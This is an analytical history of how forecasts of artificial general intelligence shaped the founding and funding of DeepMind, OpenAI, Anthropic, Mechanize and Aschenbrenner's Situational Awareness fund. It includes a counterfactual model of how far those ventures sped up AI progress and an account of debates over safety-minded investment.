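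Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the next best entry. They had trained their network for five or six days on two graphics cards. Their paper does not mention AGI. They credited a larger set of labelled images and faster hardware, and wrote that their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". Legg remembers drawing a similar argument from Kurzweil, but the three researchers had evidence for it from their own experiments. Sutskever later made forecasts himself, which he sent to OpenAI's other founders in 2017.

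Hinton and Yoshua Bengio knew Legg's date and, as he told TIME, dismissed it until 2023. By then they had spent decades on the methods that made his date look reasonable, so they did not need to believe in an early date to do the research. People who did expect AGI within their careers built DeepMind and OpenAI on those methods. The forecasts may have mattered more to the founding of companies that openly aimed at AGI than to the discoveries those companies used.

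Even Hassabis partly belongs in this comparison group. McDowell (2026) reports a talk at Stanford in which he said that as a teenager he read science fiction, biographies of Alan Turing and the physicist Richard Feynman, and Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds, mathematics and machines. He said he would have found a way to work on AI, in a university if necessary, even if DeepMind had failed. Yet he also said that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity". Many people in AI now use the word "singularity", including some whose careers were not influenced by the people who popularized it.

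### Counting the projects

Interviews with famous founders leave out most of the people who have tried to build AGI. In 2017, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who had helped run the 2009 survey of AGI researchers, published the first attempt at a full list of AGI projects. He started with projects he already knew, searched the internet and the academic literature, and asked colleagues what he had missed. He found 45 active projects in 30 countries. Most were in companies or universities, and the three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European programme to simulate the brain.

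Baum also recorded each project's stated goals. Most said they wanted to benefit humanity or advance knowledge, and few gave profit as their aim. When Baum updated the survey in 2020 with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy, they found 72 projects in 37 countries. Some of the increase may come from better searching.

A stated goal is weak evidence of a motive. A company that wants to hire idealistic researchers will say it wants to benefit humanity, whatever its founders want, and "advancing knowledge" could be the goal of someone who has read Kurzweil or someone who has never heard of him. The surveys did not cover what the founders had read. They also relied on public information, so they would have missed any project that kept its aims secret.

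Baum found that in 2017 most of the 45 projects showed no sign of working on AGI safety. People who had started a project because they feared AGI, as OpenAI's founders said they had, would be expected to do at least some safety work. So warnings probably motivated few of the projects, though those few included two of the three largest.

### What recalled motives are worth

Amodei's accounts show how much an answer can depend on the question and the year. When Wiblin asked him in 2017 about his move from physics to AI, he said that he had wanted to understand intelligence through the brain, and then AI began to work. He gave much the same answer in 2023, but in 2017 he didn't mention Kurzweil. He may have thought of the book only later, when interviewers asked how the head of an AGI company had begun, or he may have deliberately left it out. In the 2017 interview he also said that researchers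 shouldn't go around with "every other word we say being AGI", and Kurzweil's name would have embarrassed many of his colleagues. If he did leave the book out deliberately, testimony from before about 2020 understates the influence of the forecasts, though later accounts, given after the boom, may overstate it.

Memory can also make a forecast look more accurate than it was. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, an August 2024 conversation, the pseudonymous AI writer Branwen recalls following Legg's blog and says Legg predicted a first general system around 2019, human-like agents around 2025 and AGI by 2030. Legg did predict a "proto-AGI" by 2019, but his most likely year for AGI was 2025. Branwen remembers that one forecast as two stages, which match the AI of 2024 better than Legg's own words do. Branwen was not defending a company, and this error is easier to correct than a founder's memory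 of a book read at nineteen, because Legg's posts are still available.

Branwen is also a rare example of a reader whom the forecasts did not convince. In the mid-2000s he read Moravec and Kurzweil and found it "ludicrous" that a fast enough computer would somehow produce the right algorithm. He changed his mind after seeing results, especially those of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Similarly, Amodei had moved into AI only after seeing results. Both seem to have kept the forecast in mind as a hypothesis and found it persuasive once there was evidence for it.

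Interviewers seldom ask readers who never went on to build AI, and this matters more than any one person's bad memory. Suppose one in seven of the students who might later work on AI read *The Singularity Is Near*, and it changed none of their careers. Anthropic's founders included seven former leaders of OpenAI, so on average one of the seven would have read the book and could truthfully say so. To show that the book had an effect, a study would have to find that its readers went on to build AI more often than similar students who hadn't read it. Even that would not be proof, because students who already wanted to build AI were the most likely to buy the book.

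The archives of old mailing lists, such as the Extropians', are probably the closest thing to a list of the people who read Kurzweil in 2005. They contain the names of hundreds of people who discussed the singularity in the 1990s, most of whom never started an AI company.

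## How much difference the forecasts made

On 3 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky had by then been warning people about AGI for about twenty years. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind find money when respectable people would not discuss the subject, and was "critical in the decision to start openai" (post reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

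Altman had a motive to taunt Yudkowsky, who had recently been blaming people like Altman for humanity's approaching end. Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a repost of a magazine feature from that spring, points out that this could be read as trolling. Altman's three claims could still be accurate even if he meant them as a taunt, and there is other evidence on each of them.

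The claim about interest has the best support. Shane Legg and Jaan Tallinn both took superintelligence more seriously after hearing or reading Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky also reached many younger people through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction he began in 2010. The reporter who profiled him for the New York Times in 2025, in an article DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*, writes that he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who admit, a little sheepishly, that the story inspired their choice of career. The reporter doesn't name or count them, but their embarrassment suggests that they weren't boasting.

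Zack Davis, a writer from the LessWrong community, asked in 2025 why Yudkowsky had this effect on the people behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic when Ray Kurzweil did not. Davis thinks Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning sounded credible to people used to scientific language, while Kurzweil's promises of immortality reminded them of religion. In the same exchange, Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president, said that Kurzweil's implausible predictions had largely come true, but Yudkowsky's fame had grown faster because the market rewards apocalyptic warnings more than correct forecasts. Both men underrate Kurzweil's influence on the founders. Legg, John Schulman and Dario Amodei all cite his books, so it is doubtful that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else" even to get them interested in AGI.

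Altman said only that Yudkowsky "helped" DeepMind get funding, which is fair. Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel, but Thiel's partner Luke Nosek may have been the one who got the investment approved.

The evidence is thinnest for OpenAI. Altman called Yudkowsky "critical" in the decision to start it, which is a stronger word than the documents from the time justify. Altman knows his own decision best, but he was describing it almost eight years later, and his 2015 emails to Elon Musk don't mention Yudkowsky. Any influence Yudkowsky had probably came through Nick Bostrom's book, which drew on the same arguments.

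### Yudkowsky and Thiel look back

Yudkowsky did not take Altman's post as a compliment. On a podcast in early 2023, Digital Wala India reports, he described weeping alone at night after OpenAI's creation because this was "what humanity will elect to do". In a passage collected by the quotation site Quotewise, he recalls a conference about the looming risk of AI disaster and says it led to OpenAI, "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He thought the founders had misunderstood the problem by worrying that a secret elite would get AI. His own worry was that nobody knew how to build it properly, which giving everyone access did not address.

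He is presumably describing the Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015, which he attended with Musk and Ilya Sutskever. If so, he accepts that an event meant to prevent a disaster helped to produce a new AGI company, but he does not say that his own warnings did. A LessWrong commenter has claimed that Yudkowsky himself admits he mainly helped create DeepMind and OpenAI and made the situation much worse. That admission is hearsay, since another commenter remembered such statements only vaguely.

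By 2025 he wanted governments to shut down all the companies. He told the Times that OpenAI's management was worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees were better, but that the law should treat the companies alike regardless. He had also stopped forecasting dates, though in 2000 he had set a target date of 2010 for the singularity and asked volunteers to help him meet it. He said people used to trade timelines the way they traded astrological signs, and that if the chance of disaster is large, it hardly matters that nobody knows when it will happen.

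Thiel has the opposite regret. In a talk at the Oxford Union in January 2023, transcribed in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he said the Singularity Institute had once pushed an "accelerationist utopian" view of technology in which progress needed to go faster, with a little care. When he got back in touch with its people around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard. He felt they had gone from transhumanism, the wish to improve humans through technology, to something "Luddite". He saw confirmation in an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky announced that humanity would not solve the problem of controlling AI and should try to "die with slightly more dignity".

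Thiel's chronology is wrong. By about 2001 Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, had lost faith in simply hurrying the singularity, and Thiel began funding the institute in 2005, so he was paying for warnings from the start, whether or not he listened to them. His opinion of Yudkowsky has fallen further since. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer* reports on leaked recordings of lectures in which Thiel looked for the Antichrist among critics of technology. Still, the donations were a good investment for someone who wanted AGI sooner, because he met the founders of DeepMind through them.

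### The speed-up as a calculation

Altman's claim is about cause, so it depends on what would have happened otherwise. One way to handle this is to break the question into parts and put a number on each. Let the forecasting circle be the people and institutions that grew up around the singularity forecasts, including the Singularity Institute and its Summit. Then let

- p be the chance that nobody would have funded DeepMind without the circle
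- s be the number of months by which DeepMind advanced the field
- q be the chance that OpenAI's founding depended on DeepMind's existence
- r be the number of months by which OpenAI advanced the field.

If someone would have funded DeepMind anyway, the circle made no difference by this route. If nobody would have, the field would have lost DeepMind's s months and, with probability q, OpenAI's r months as well. The expected speed-up is therefore

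p × (s + q × r)

If p is 0.3, s is 6, q is 0.6 and r is 18, the bracket comes to 6 + 10.8, or 16.8 months, and multiplying by 0.3 gives about 5 months. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The formula is useful mainly for showing which disagreements matter. The table varies p and r, with s fixed at 6 and q at 0.6.

| Chance that DeepMind needed the circle (p) | r = 6 months | r = 18 months | r = 36 months |
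|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 0.8 | 7.7 | 13.4 | 22.1 |

With r at 18, the estimated effect ranges from less than two months, if Thiel's money was easy to replace, to more than a year, if it was nearly irreplaceable. Almost two-thirds of the effect comes through OpenAI. If DeepMind's own research had made no difference, the effect in the middle case would still be 3.2 months.

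### Could DeepMind have found other money?

Hassabis wanted to build AGI before he met Thiel, and not because of a forecast. Fortune traces his ambition to a childhood interest in astronomy, cosmology and chess, and he has said he would have worked on AI in a university if DeepMind had failed. These facts lower p, though a university group would have been much smaller and probably slower. Legg's history raises p. He returned to university because he believed Kurzweil's forecast, and he and Hassabis bonded at a lecture on the dangers of AI. Without the circle, Hassabis might have had a different partner or none.

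The founders had trouble persuading investors. Hassabis told a Stanford audience in 2026 that he had pitched a few venture capitalists in 2010 on a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. "And people were quite confused," he said, as McDowell reports. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, he recalled that almost nobody was working in AI that year and everyone thought it was a dead end. Sebastian Mallaby, author of a history of DeepMind, says much the same about the investors of the time, according to a podcast summary by Shortform (2026).

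Successful founders tend to remember having been alone, and "everyone" is an exaggeration. Vicarious started in the same year as DeepMind with the same aim, and Google began a neural network group in 2011. But Hassabis spent a year preparing for a short conversation with one investor, which suggests he had few easier options.

DeepMind had some other possible backers. The financier David Gammon was interested, and Horizons Ventures, which has no known tie to the Summit, later bought shares. Musk is a weaker candidate because he met Hassabis through Thiel's firm. The $15 million that Vicarious raised in 2012 is only weak evidence that money was available elsewhere, because Thiel's firm was one of the investors.

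After the end of 2012 the founders would hardly have needed Thiel, because Google had just hired Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, and large companies were competing for anyone who understood neural networks. A refusal from Thiel in 2010 would probably have delayed DeepMind by two or three years, unless the founders had given up or taken other jobs in the meantime. The chance that DeepMind would have found no money in 2010 may well be above one half, but if p in the formula is set that high, s should include only what the field would have lost from a delay. If s instead includes the larger loss from the company never starting, p should be much smaller.

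### How far DeepMind moved the field

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg where AI would have been without DeepMind. "I think we have accelerated capabilities," Legg said, "but again, the counterfactuals are quite difficult." He pointed out that DeepMind could take on bigger projects, with bigger teams, than most academic groups, and that AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, had changed some people's minds. But DeepMind had nothing to do with the 2012 ImageNet result, which he considered very influential in attracting investment, and other organisations also had significant resources. Because researchers about to publish an idea often find that someone else has nearly the same one, he thought much of DeepMind's work "would have happened before too long anyway".

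Legg's answer is more credible than most testimony of this kind because he has reasons both to overstate and to understate his company's influence. As a founder, he would presumably like the company to have mattered, but he has feared AGI since before he founded it and would prefer not to have brought AGI closer.

The ImageNet result limits s. Hinton's group and Google's own AI group were both working without DeepMind's help, so investment in neural networks would have grown quickly after 2012 anyway.

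DeepMind's particular contribution was to combine neural networks with learning from reward. Hassabis said at Stanford that for months the system could not win a single game of Pong, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026). The program that learned to play from raw pixels became the foundation for AlphaGo, and Hassabis calls this breakthrough "the start of the modern AI era". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in China, and two months later the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI. Officials must have been working on the plan before that match, but the victories probably made it easier to justify.

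ChatGPT came from a different line of research. Google researchers outside DeepMind invented the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build a series of ever larger language models. A summary of Mallaby's conversation with Topol describes DeepMind's handling of transformers as a strategic "miss" that propelled OpenAI. DeepMind put more resources into language models only after seeing GPT-3 in 2020. Legg does not count even AlphaFold, DeepMind's celebrated program for predicting protein shapes, as a likely step towards AGI.

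Six months therefore looks like a generous value of s for the arrival of ChatGPT, and most of it would come from the money and people that AlphaGo attracted. The value could be higher for AGI. Legg told Patel that language models mostly imitated their data and that real creativity would require searching through possibilities, as AlphaGo had done when it found a famous move that human players thought very unlikely. AI companies have since relied heavily on learning from reward to train language models to reason. DeepMind had already spent ten years developing such methods, and its early work may have saved other companies some time.

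### What OpenAI owed to DeepMind

OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first. Even without DeepMind, Google would have been a formidable rival, since it had Hinton, its own AI group and more computing power than anyone. Larry Page's opinions would still have alarmed Musk. But in private Musk and the others worried more about Hassabis than about the rest of Google, and DeepMind's Atari program was one of the results that impressed Altman in early 2015. A reasonable estimate of q is 0.6, but 0.4 and 0.8 are also reasonable.

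The evidence about r is better, because OpenAI's rivals had the same technology and did less with it. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, concluded that no other company, even in Silicon Valley, spent as much on enlarging language models until after ChatGPT. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, urged his division to pool its computers and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a project without a clear idea of its use.

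The sizes of the models suggest a smaller lead. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A year later Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion, about eleven times as many. If the largest models had kept growing at that rate, someone would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in about January 2021. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, roughly eight months earlier. This probably underestimates OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI had helped set the pace and Microsoft was its partner. It also leaves out the time others would have needed to turn a large model into a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted. A lead of eighteen months is believable, and some critics of OpenAI guess a few years.

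The formula also leaves out a route that Altman's post describes. It counts OpenAI only when DeepMind's existence caused it, but the circle may have influenced OpenAI's founders directly, through Bostrom and the people who read Altman's drafts. Let u be the chance that they would not have started OpenAI without those warnings, even with DeepMind inside Google. If the two kinds of dependence are independent of each other, the chance that OpenAI needed the circle in one way or the other is 1 − (1 − pq)(1 − u), and the whole speed-up becomes

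p × s + r × [1 − (1 − pq)(1 − u)]

With the original inputs, the estimate rises from 5 months to 8 if u is 0.2, and to 12.4 if u is 0.5. It therefore depends about as much on whether the warnings were really "critical" to OpenAI as on whether Thiel was replaceable, and the evidence that they were critical is weaker.

### Safety staff and worried founders

Speeding up AGI by months is a harm only in the eyes of people who think AGI is dangerous, and they should also count the safety work of founders who shared that worry. Legg told Patel that DeepMind, as the first AGI company, had always had an AGI safety group, and that the papers it published over many years gave the field some credibility. By 2023 the company was testing models for dangerous abilities and trying to understand their inner workings. One team was developing a method in which AI systems debate a proposed action so that people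 can judge it more easily.

The group began very small. Its first recruit, in about 2013, had already published on AGI safety but insisted on working part-time to protect his career. By then, believers in AGI could find investors and programmers, but they could not fill even one full-time safety post at the company most likely to want one. People persuaded by the forecasts went into capability work sooner than safety work because capability work already had journals, jobs and prestige.

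Another benefit may be that people worried about AI's dangers ended up in charge. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, argued this in November 2023, just after the board had dismissed and reinstated Altman. Achiam (2023) called Altman's record on safety "far from perfect" but better by a huge margin than the next most likely outcomes. He disclosed that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI, and said that in 2019 he had firmly opposed selling its technology because he feared what the incentives would do to the company. A LessWrong commenter made a similar case for DeepMind and OpenAI, saying that ten years earlier he had expected AGI to come from finance or from large technology firms that gave no thought to the danger.

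This argument holds only if the founders stay cautious when doing so conflicts with their other interests. DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google on condition that nobody would use their technology for military purposes. In 2026 a DeepMind researcher, Alex Turner, resigned and described how he had failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything. In an October 2022 email, which Willison reproduces, Altman wrote about giving away a small model, hoping to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful ones, so caution was probably not his only motive.

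The companies also held back some of their models, and any estimate of how much they sped up AI should subtract the effect of those decisions. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT set off the AI boom, and chose not to release it. In April 2026 it delayed the release of a much stronger model, Mythos. OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 for about nine months, and its staff gave the risk of misuse as the reason.

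Founders also benefit from expressing fear, so it is a poor guide to their character. Tallinn told Hsu in April 2026 that AI company leaders who acknowledge the danger have more legitimacy with their staff, many of whom understand that AI could get out of control. He suggested that Mark Zuckerberg had to pay enormous sums for researchers partly because his company dismissed the risk. Tallinn thinks many of the leaders are sincere, but by his reasoning an insincere leader would also express fear.

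### "Money that doesn't care"

Tallinn got in touch with Yudkowsky after reading his essays, and in March 2009 they talked for four hours at a restaurant in San Francisco's airport. Tallinn came away convinced. He gave money to the institute and began buying shares in companies that might build what he feared. He explained why in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023): "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care."

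A company that is raising money sells a limited number of shares, so any that Tallinn buys can't go to an investor interested only in profit. Owning them may also make the founders more willing to listen to him. He told Labenz in *Pausing the AI Revolution* that his involvement with DeepMind began when he walked up to Hassabis at a conference, and he eventually joined the board. Unlike venture capitalists, he was investing his own money and had no boss, so he could side with founders who felt uneasy about a profitable contract. By 2023 he had invested in about 180 start-ups, roughly half a dozen of which did basic AI research.

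He knew that his money might speed these companies up. In 2024 he told Hsu that his main constraint was not to accelerate them, so he was always a small investor. That description fits DeepMind, where he ended up with about 1 percent, but it fits Anthropic less well, because he led its first round. He told Semafor that he had mixed feelings about that investment, because a company focused on safety was a good thing but "this is proliferation", and another competitor might make everyone move faster.

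A second problem with displacement is that an investor whom Tallinn keeps out of one company can put the money into a rival. DeepMind had few rivals when it raised its early rounds, so keeping careless investors out of it may have kept their money out of AGI altogether. By 2021 investors had several AGI companies to choose from, so buying shares in the most careful one did little to reduce the total that careless investors put into the field.

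In April 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". The month before, the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had asked all laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Neither Anthropic nor the other AI laboratories he had funded signed. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the company did not sign petitions as a matter of policy. Tallinn complained that people at the laboratories were concerned in private but avoided any public step to address their concerns. His investments had let him talk to the right people but had not changed what their companies did. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious laboratory, but he wasn't sure that anyone, including Anthropic, should be doing such work. He now wanted governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model.

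Three years later Tallinn told Hsu more about what had gone wrong. He said Hassabis had planned to get well ahead in AI, then stop and use the time to make the technology safe. The plan failed once OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI. People and ideas moved between the companies so freely that none stayed far ahead, and a company that slowed down would only drop out of the race. If Tallinn is right, each laboratory founded to be safer than DeepMind reduced the time DeepMind had planned to use for safety.

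He was no more confident about his donations. Understanding a model better can make it safer, but it also lets engineers make it cheaper or more capable. As a result, much of the research that safety donors funded ended up helping capability work. He estimated that the world was spending about a trillion dollars a year on AI infrastructure and training, and less than a billion on safety. "Sign uncertainties are everywhere," he told Hsu, meaning that someone in his position can be fairly sure of having an effect but much less sure whether it is good or bad.

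### Moderate accelerationists

Some critics in the AI safety community think the main effect of Anthropic's founders, and others like them, is clearly to speed up AGI. The critics call such people "moderate accelerationists", where "moderate" distinguishes those who worry about AGI and sometimes delay a release from those who openly want AI to develop as fast as possible.

The main charge concerns GPT-3. According to Hao's book, Amodei wanted to train it on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when people considered a few dozen a lot. Some of his colleagues preferred to grow the models gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should enlarge its model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, which would leave time to make it safe before less careful companies caught up. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and researchers at Google, DeepMind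 and Facebook asked their managers for resources to build something similar.

The critics add that the founders published what competitors needed to know, including the measurements of how error falls with computing power. They make a similar complaint about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Amodei, the safety researcher Paul Christiano and several colleagues developed it in 2017 as a way to convey human goals to machines. It later turned raw language models into assistants that ordinary people would pay for.

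Google's hesitation is evidence against the view that somebody else would soon have done all this, at least for the years from 2020 to 2022. This is the same dispute as the one over r.

Christiano has defended the speed-up itself. He argues that if laboratories had held back, chips would have kept improving, and someone could later have used them all at once to jump from weak systems to very powerful ones with little warning. He believes this effect was real and guesses that it outweighed all the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. His argument also implies that r is smaller for AGI than for ChatGPT, because laboratories that started later would have caught up quickly. The critics answer that the better chips would not have existed, because progress in AI caused much of the progress in hardware. OpenAI's demand led Microsoft to build data centres and Nvidia to make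 more chips. The critics are surely right about the years since ChatGPT, when AI became the main reason for building data centres.

Others defend the founders by arguing that if everyone who fears AGI refuses to build it, people who fear it less will do the work, and the time gained may be short. The critics would accept that outcome. They say that if Facebook's researchers had led the way, opponents would at least have understood their situation, whereas safety-minded builders gave the impression that somebody was taking care of the problem. This argument seems too hopeful about what the opponents would have achieved. But the critics have a good case on GPT-3 in particular, because Amodei chose the faster course when colleagues were proposing a slower one.

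An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has rejected the whole account and said that many of its factual claims were wrong. He also said he had written down conditions under which he would resign, some before he joined and others as new company policies came up. One of the conditions is a severe or wilful violation of the company's safety policy.

Tallinn has also answered critics of his own role. He accepts that it is fair to ask why a man who fears AI invests in it, but he denies that Anthropic needed him. He says its founders could have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, and he thinks they preferred investors who would not press them for profit. If so, his money did not speed Anthropic up, though his name may have helped it recruit. He also spends the proceeds of his AI investments on safety. The shares are worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when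 he expects safety work to need the money most.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has discussed these questions with Yudkowsky since the 1990s, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, and he worried that owning a share would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn has said that this consideration also made him hesitate, and that he talked to Yudkowsky before investing. It isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined.

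## Whether forecasters since 2024 have repeated the pattern

Tallinn invested in AGI companies with misgivings, and Dai stayed out. Some younger forecasters had fewer doubts. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a 22-year-old who had just lost his job on OpenAI's safety staff, published a long forecast of AGI and started an investment fund to bet on it. In April 2025 three researchers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI, founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. The same month Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI a year earlier, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario meant to alarm the public. By then the field already had plenty of money and attention, so these forecasts may well have had less effect than Legg's.

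### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner came from the safety community. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, reports that at Columbia University he co-founded a chapter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and funds much safety work. He then worked for Sam Bankman-Fried's charity until Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which sought ways to control machines far smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking information. He says he only shared a planning document for comments, and that the company really objected to his memo about its weak security. OpenAI denies this.

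Two months later he published "Situational Awareness" online, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Kurzweil had extrapolated from the falling price of computing, while Aschenbrenner extrapolated from growth in the computing power used to train companies' best models and in the efficiency of the algorithms. Each was growing about 3.2-fold a year, so together they produced a tenfold gain every year, or 10,000-fold from GPT-4 in 2023 to 2027. A gain of roughly that size separated GPT-2, which he compared to a preschool child, from GPT-4, which he compared to a bright secondary-school pupil. He argued that another such step could produce a machine able to do an AI researcher's job.

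The growth rates came from data, but the school ages were his own impression. According to measurements OpenAI researchers published in 2020, 10,000 times as much computing power cuts a language model's error by 37 percent, but nobody can predict from that relationship which abilities the improvement will bring.

An expert on AI governance told Goldman that in the essay Aschenbrenner had taken "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. Aschenbrenner was writing for investors and governments, and he wanted them to see how soon AGI might come and what the United States would lose by falling behind China.

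### A fund built on a date

Aschenbrenner launched his fund, also called Situational Awareness, along with the essay. *About* lists its first backers as Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. He hired Carl Shulman as director of research. Shulman had told Legg in 2009 that Legg's 90 percent range for AGI was too narrow, and had worked at Clarium Capital, Peter Thiel's hedge fund.

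In a June 2024 interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner explained why he would start an investment firm when he expected AGI within a few years. He thought capital would matter enormously in the decade after AGI, and that people who invested before others expected AGI could make a hundred times their money. He also wanted to speak freely, which people inside the laboratories couldn't do. His own intelligence would lose value if machines could soon do the same work, he reasoned, so it made sense to use it to make money first. If AGI didn't come, he said, he would still be intelligent and in his twenties, though the firm would do badly.

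That reasoning depends on the date, so this is a fairly clear case of a forecast changing what someone did. Losing his job made the change easier, as Webmind's collapse had for Legg, although some former colleagues suspect he was already planning the fund while at OpenAI.

Of the five ways a forecast can recruit, persuading investors is the obvious one here, but two of his backers knew him before the essay appeared. Patrick Collison had met him at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman got to know him after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. As with DeepMind, people who shared an interest in the subject had already found one another. Graham Duncan, an experienced investor in hedge funds, is a better example of a reader the essay recruited. He told Goldman that he found it provocative, and he put in his own money and became an adviser.

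By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. It bet on what AI companies would need to buy, and by early 2026 its largest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells (Fortune, 2026). *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the fund grew to $45 billion and borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. A fund that borrows three dollars for each of its own loses everything if its investments fall by 25 percent. In July 2026, as traders began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, some of the fund's main holdings fell by 30 percent. Lenders demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to provide it, and the sales pushed prices down further. It then sold most of its listed shares to the hedge fund Citadel at more than 10 percent below the market price.

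The fund had about $10 billion left. Aschenbrenner told his investors that it was down 67 percent for July but still up 80 percent for the year, so their money must have grown about five and a half times by the end of June. If a 67 percent loss left $10 billion, the fund held about $30 billion at the start of July, so the $45 billion may be an earlier peak or a different way of counting. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* puts the total before the crisis at more than $20 billion.

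Two years earlier, Patel had asked Aschenbrenner about dot-com investors who were right about the internet but lost money because their timing was wrong. Aschenbrenner answered that avoiding ruinous losses was "task number one and two".

Aschenbrenner was soon investing again. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a new $400 million bet in August. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that the fund held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power, at the end of September, and that those shares fell 58 percent in October. It isn't known whether he sold before the fall. By November he was talking to banks about borrowing again and considering raising more money in 2027.

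### Did the fund speed anything up?

Some people in the safety community think Aschenbrenner's fund repeated the pattern. A former strategist in effective altruism told Goldman that at the fund's size "you're meaningfully providing capital", and that talk of a race to AGI becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. chanamessinger, who wrote about the fund on an effective altruism forum, worried that its backers cared more about technological progress than about risk, which would give the fund reasons to oppose any slowdown. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and former roommate of Aschenbrenner's, sees the fund as a way for Aschenbrenner to gain a credible voice by betting on his own beliefs.

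The strategist's point about capital is weaker than it sounds, because a company gets none of the money when a fund buys its listed shares from another investor. Such demand raises the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later, but the fund was one buyer among thousands. The July crisis also forced the fund to sell most of what it had bought, whereas Thiel could not have withdrawn his £1.4 million from DeepMind in a week.

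Its investment in Anthropic is closer to what Thiel and Tallinn did. Hedgeweek estimates the stake at $5 billion. Chowdhury's *The 23 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of February 2026* lists a single Anthropic round of $30 billion. Even if Aschenbrenner had paid the full $5 billion directly to the company, his money would have equaled only a sixth of that round. He probably paid much less, since Anthropic's value has risen steeply. Anthropic would almost certainly have raised the money from others if he had not invested.

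### Mechanize

The founders of Mechanize had been professional forecasters. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, where Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also worked. Besiroglu and Barnett had earlier worked at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, according to the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle. On 17 April 2025, the three announced in *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that they would build what AI companies needed for "the full automation of the economy". They called the market absurdly large because the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, and they wanted automation to bring abundance as soon as possible.

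Mechanize sells environments for reinforcement learning, the method DeepMind used on Atari games. An environment is a simulated workplace in which an AI system attempts a realistic task, such as fixing a bug in a large program. A grading program checks the result and supplies the reward. Office work usually has no built-in score like a video game's, so somebody has to design both the task and the grading. Barnett and colleagues wrote that AI models were unreliable and could not carry out long plans without "going off the rails", and they expected practice in such environments to fix this.

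In an interview that Patel released that same month, founders Erdil and Besiroglu said that AGI was still about thirty years away, so a forecast of AGI in the next few years can't have been their reason for starting the company. They saw large benefits in AI and little reason to wait, because they thought the usual arguments about its dangers were weak.

Their forecasting work may also have influenced them more practically, by showing them what a company could sell to remove the obstacles holding AI back. Epoch brought the three founders together. Friedman, Gross and Patrick Collison, who had financed Aschenbrenner's venture, also invested in Mechanize, as did Patel and Douglas. Forecasting therefore drew people into these ventures mainly by connecting them and persuading investors.

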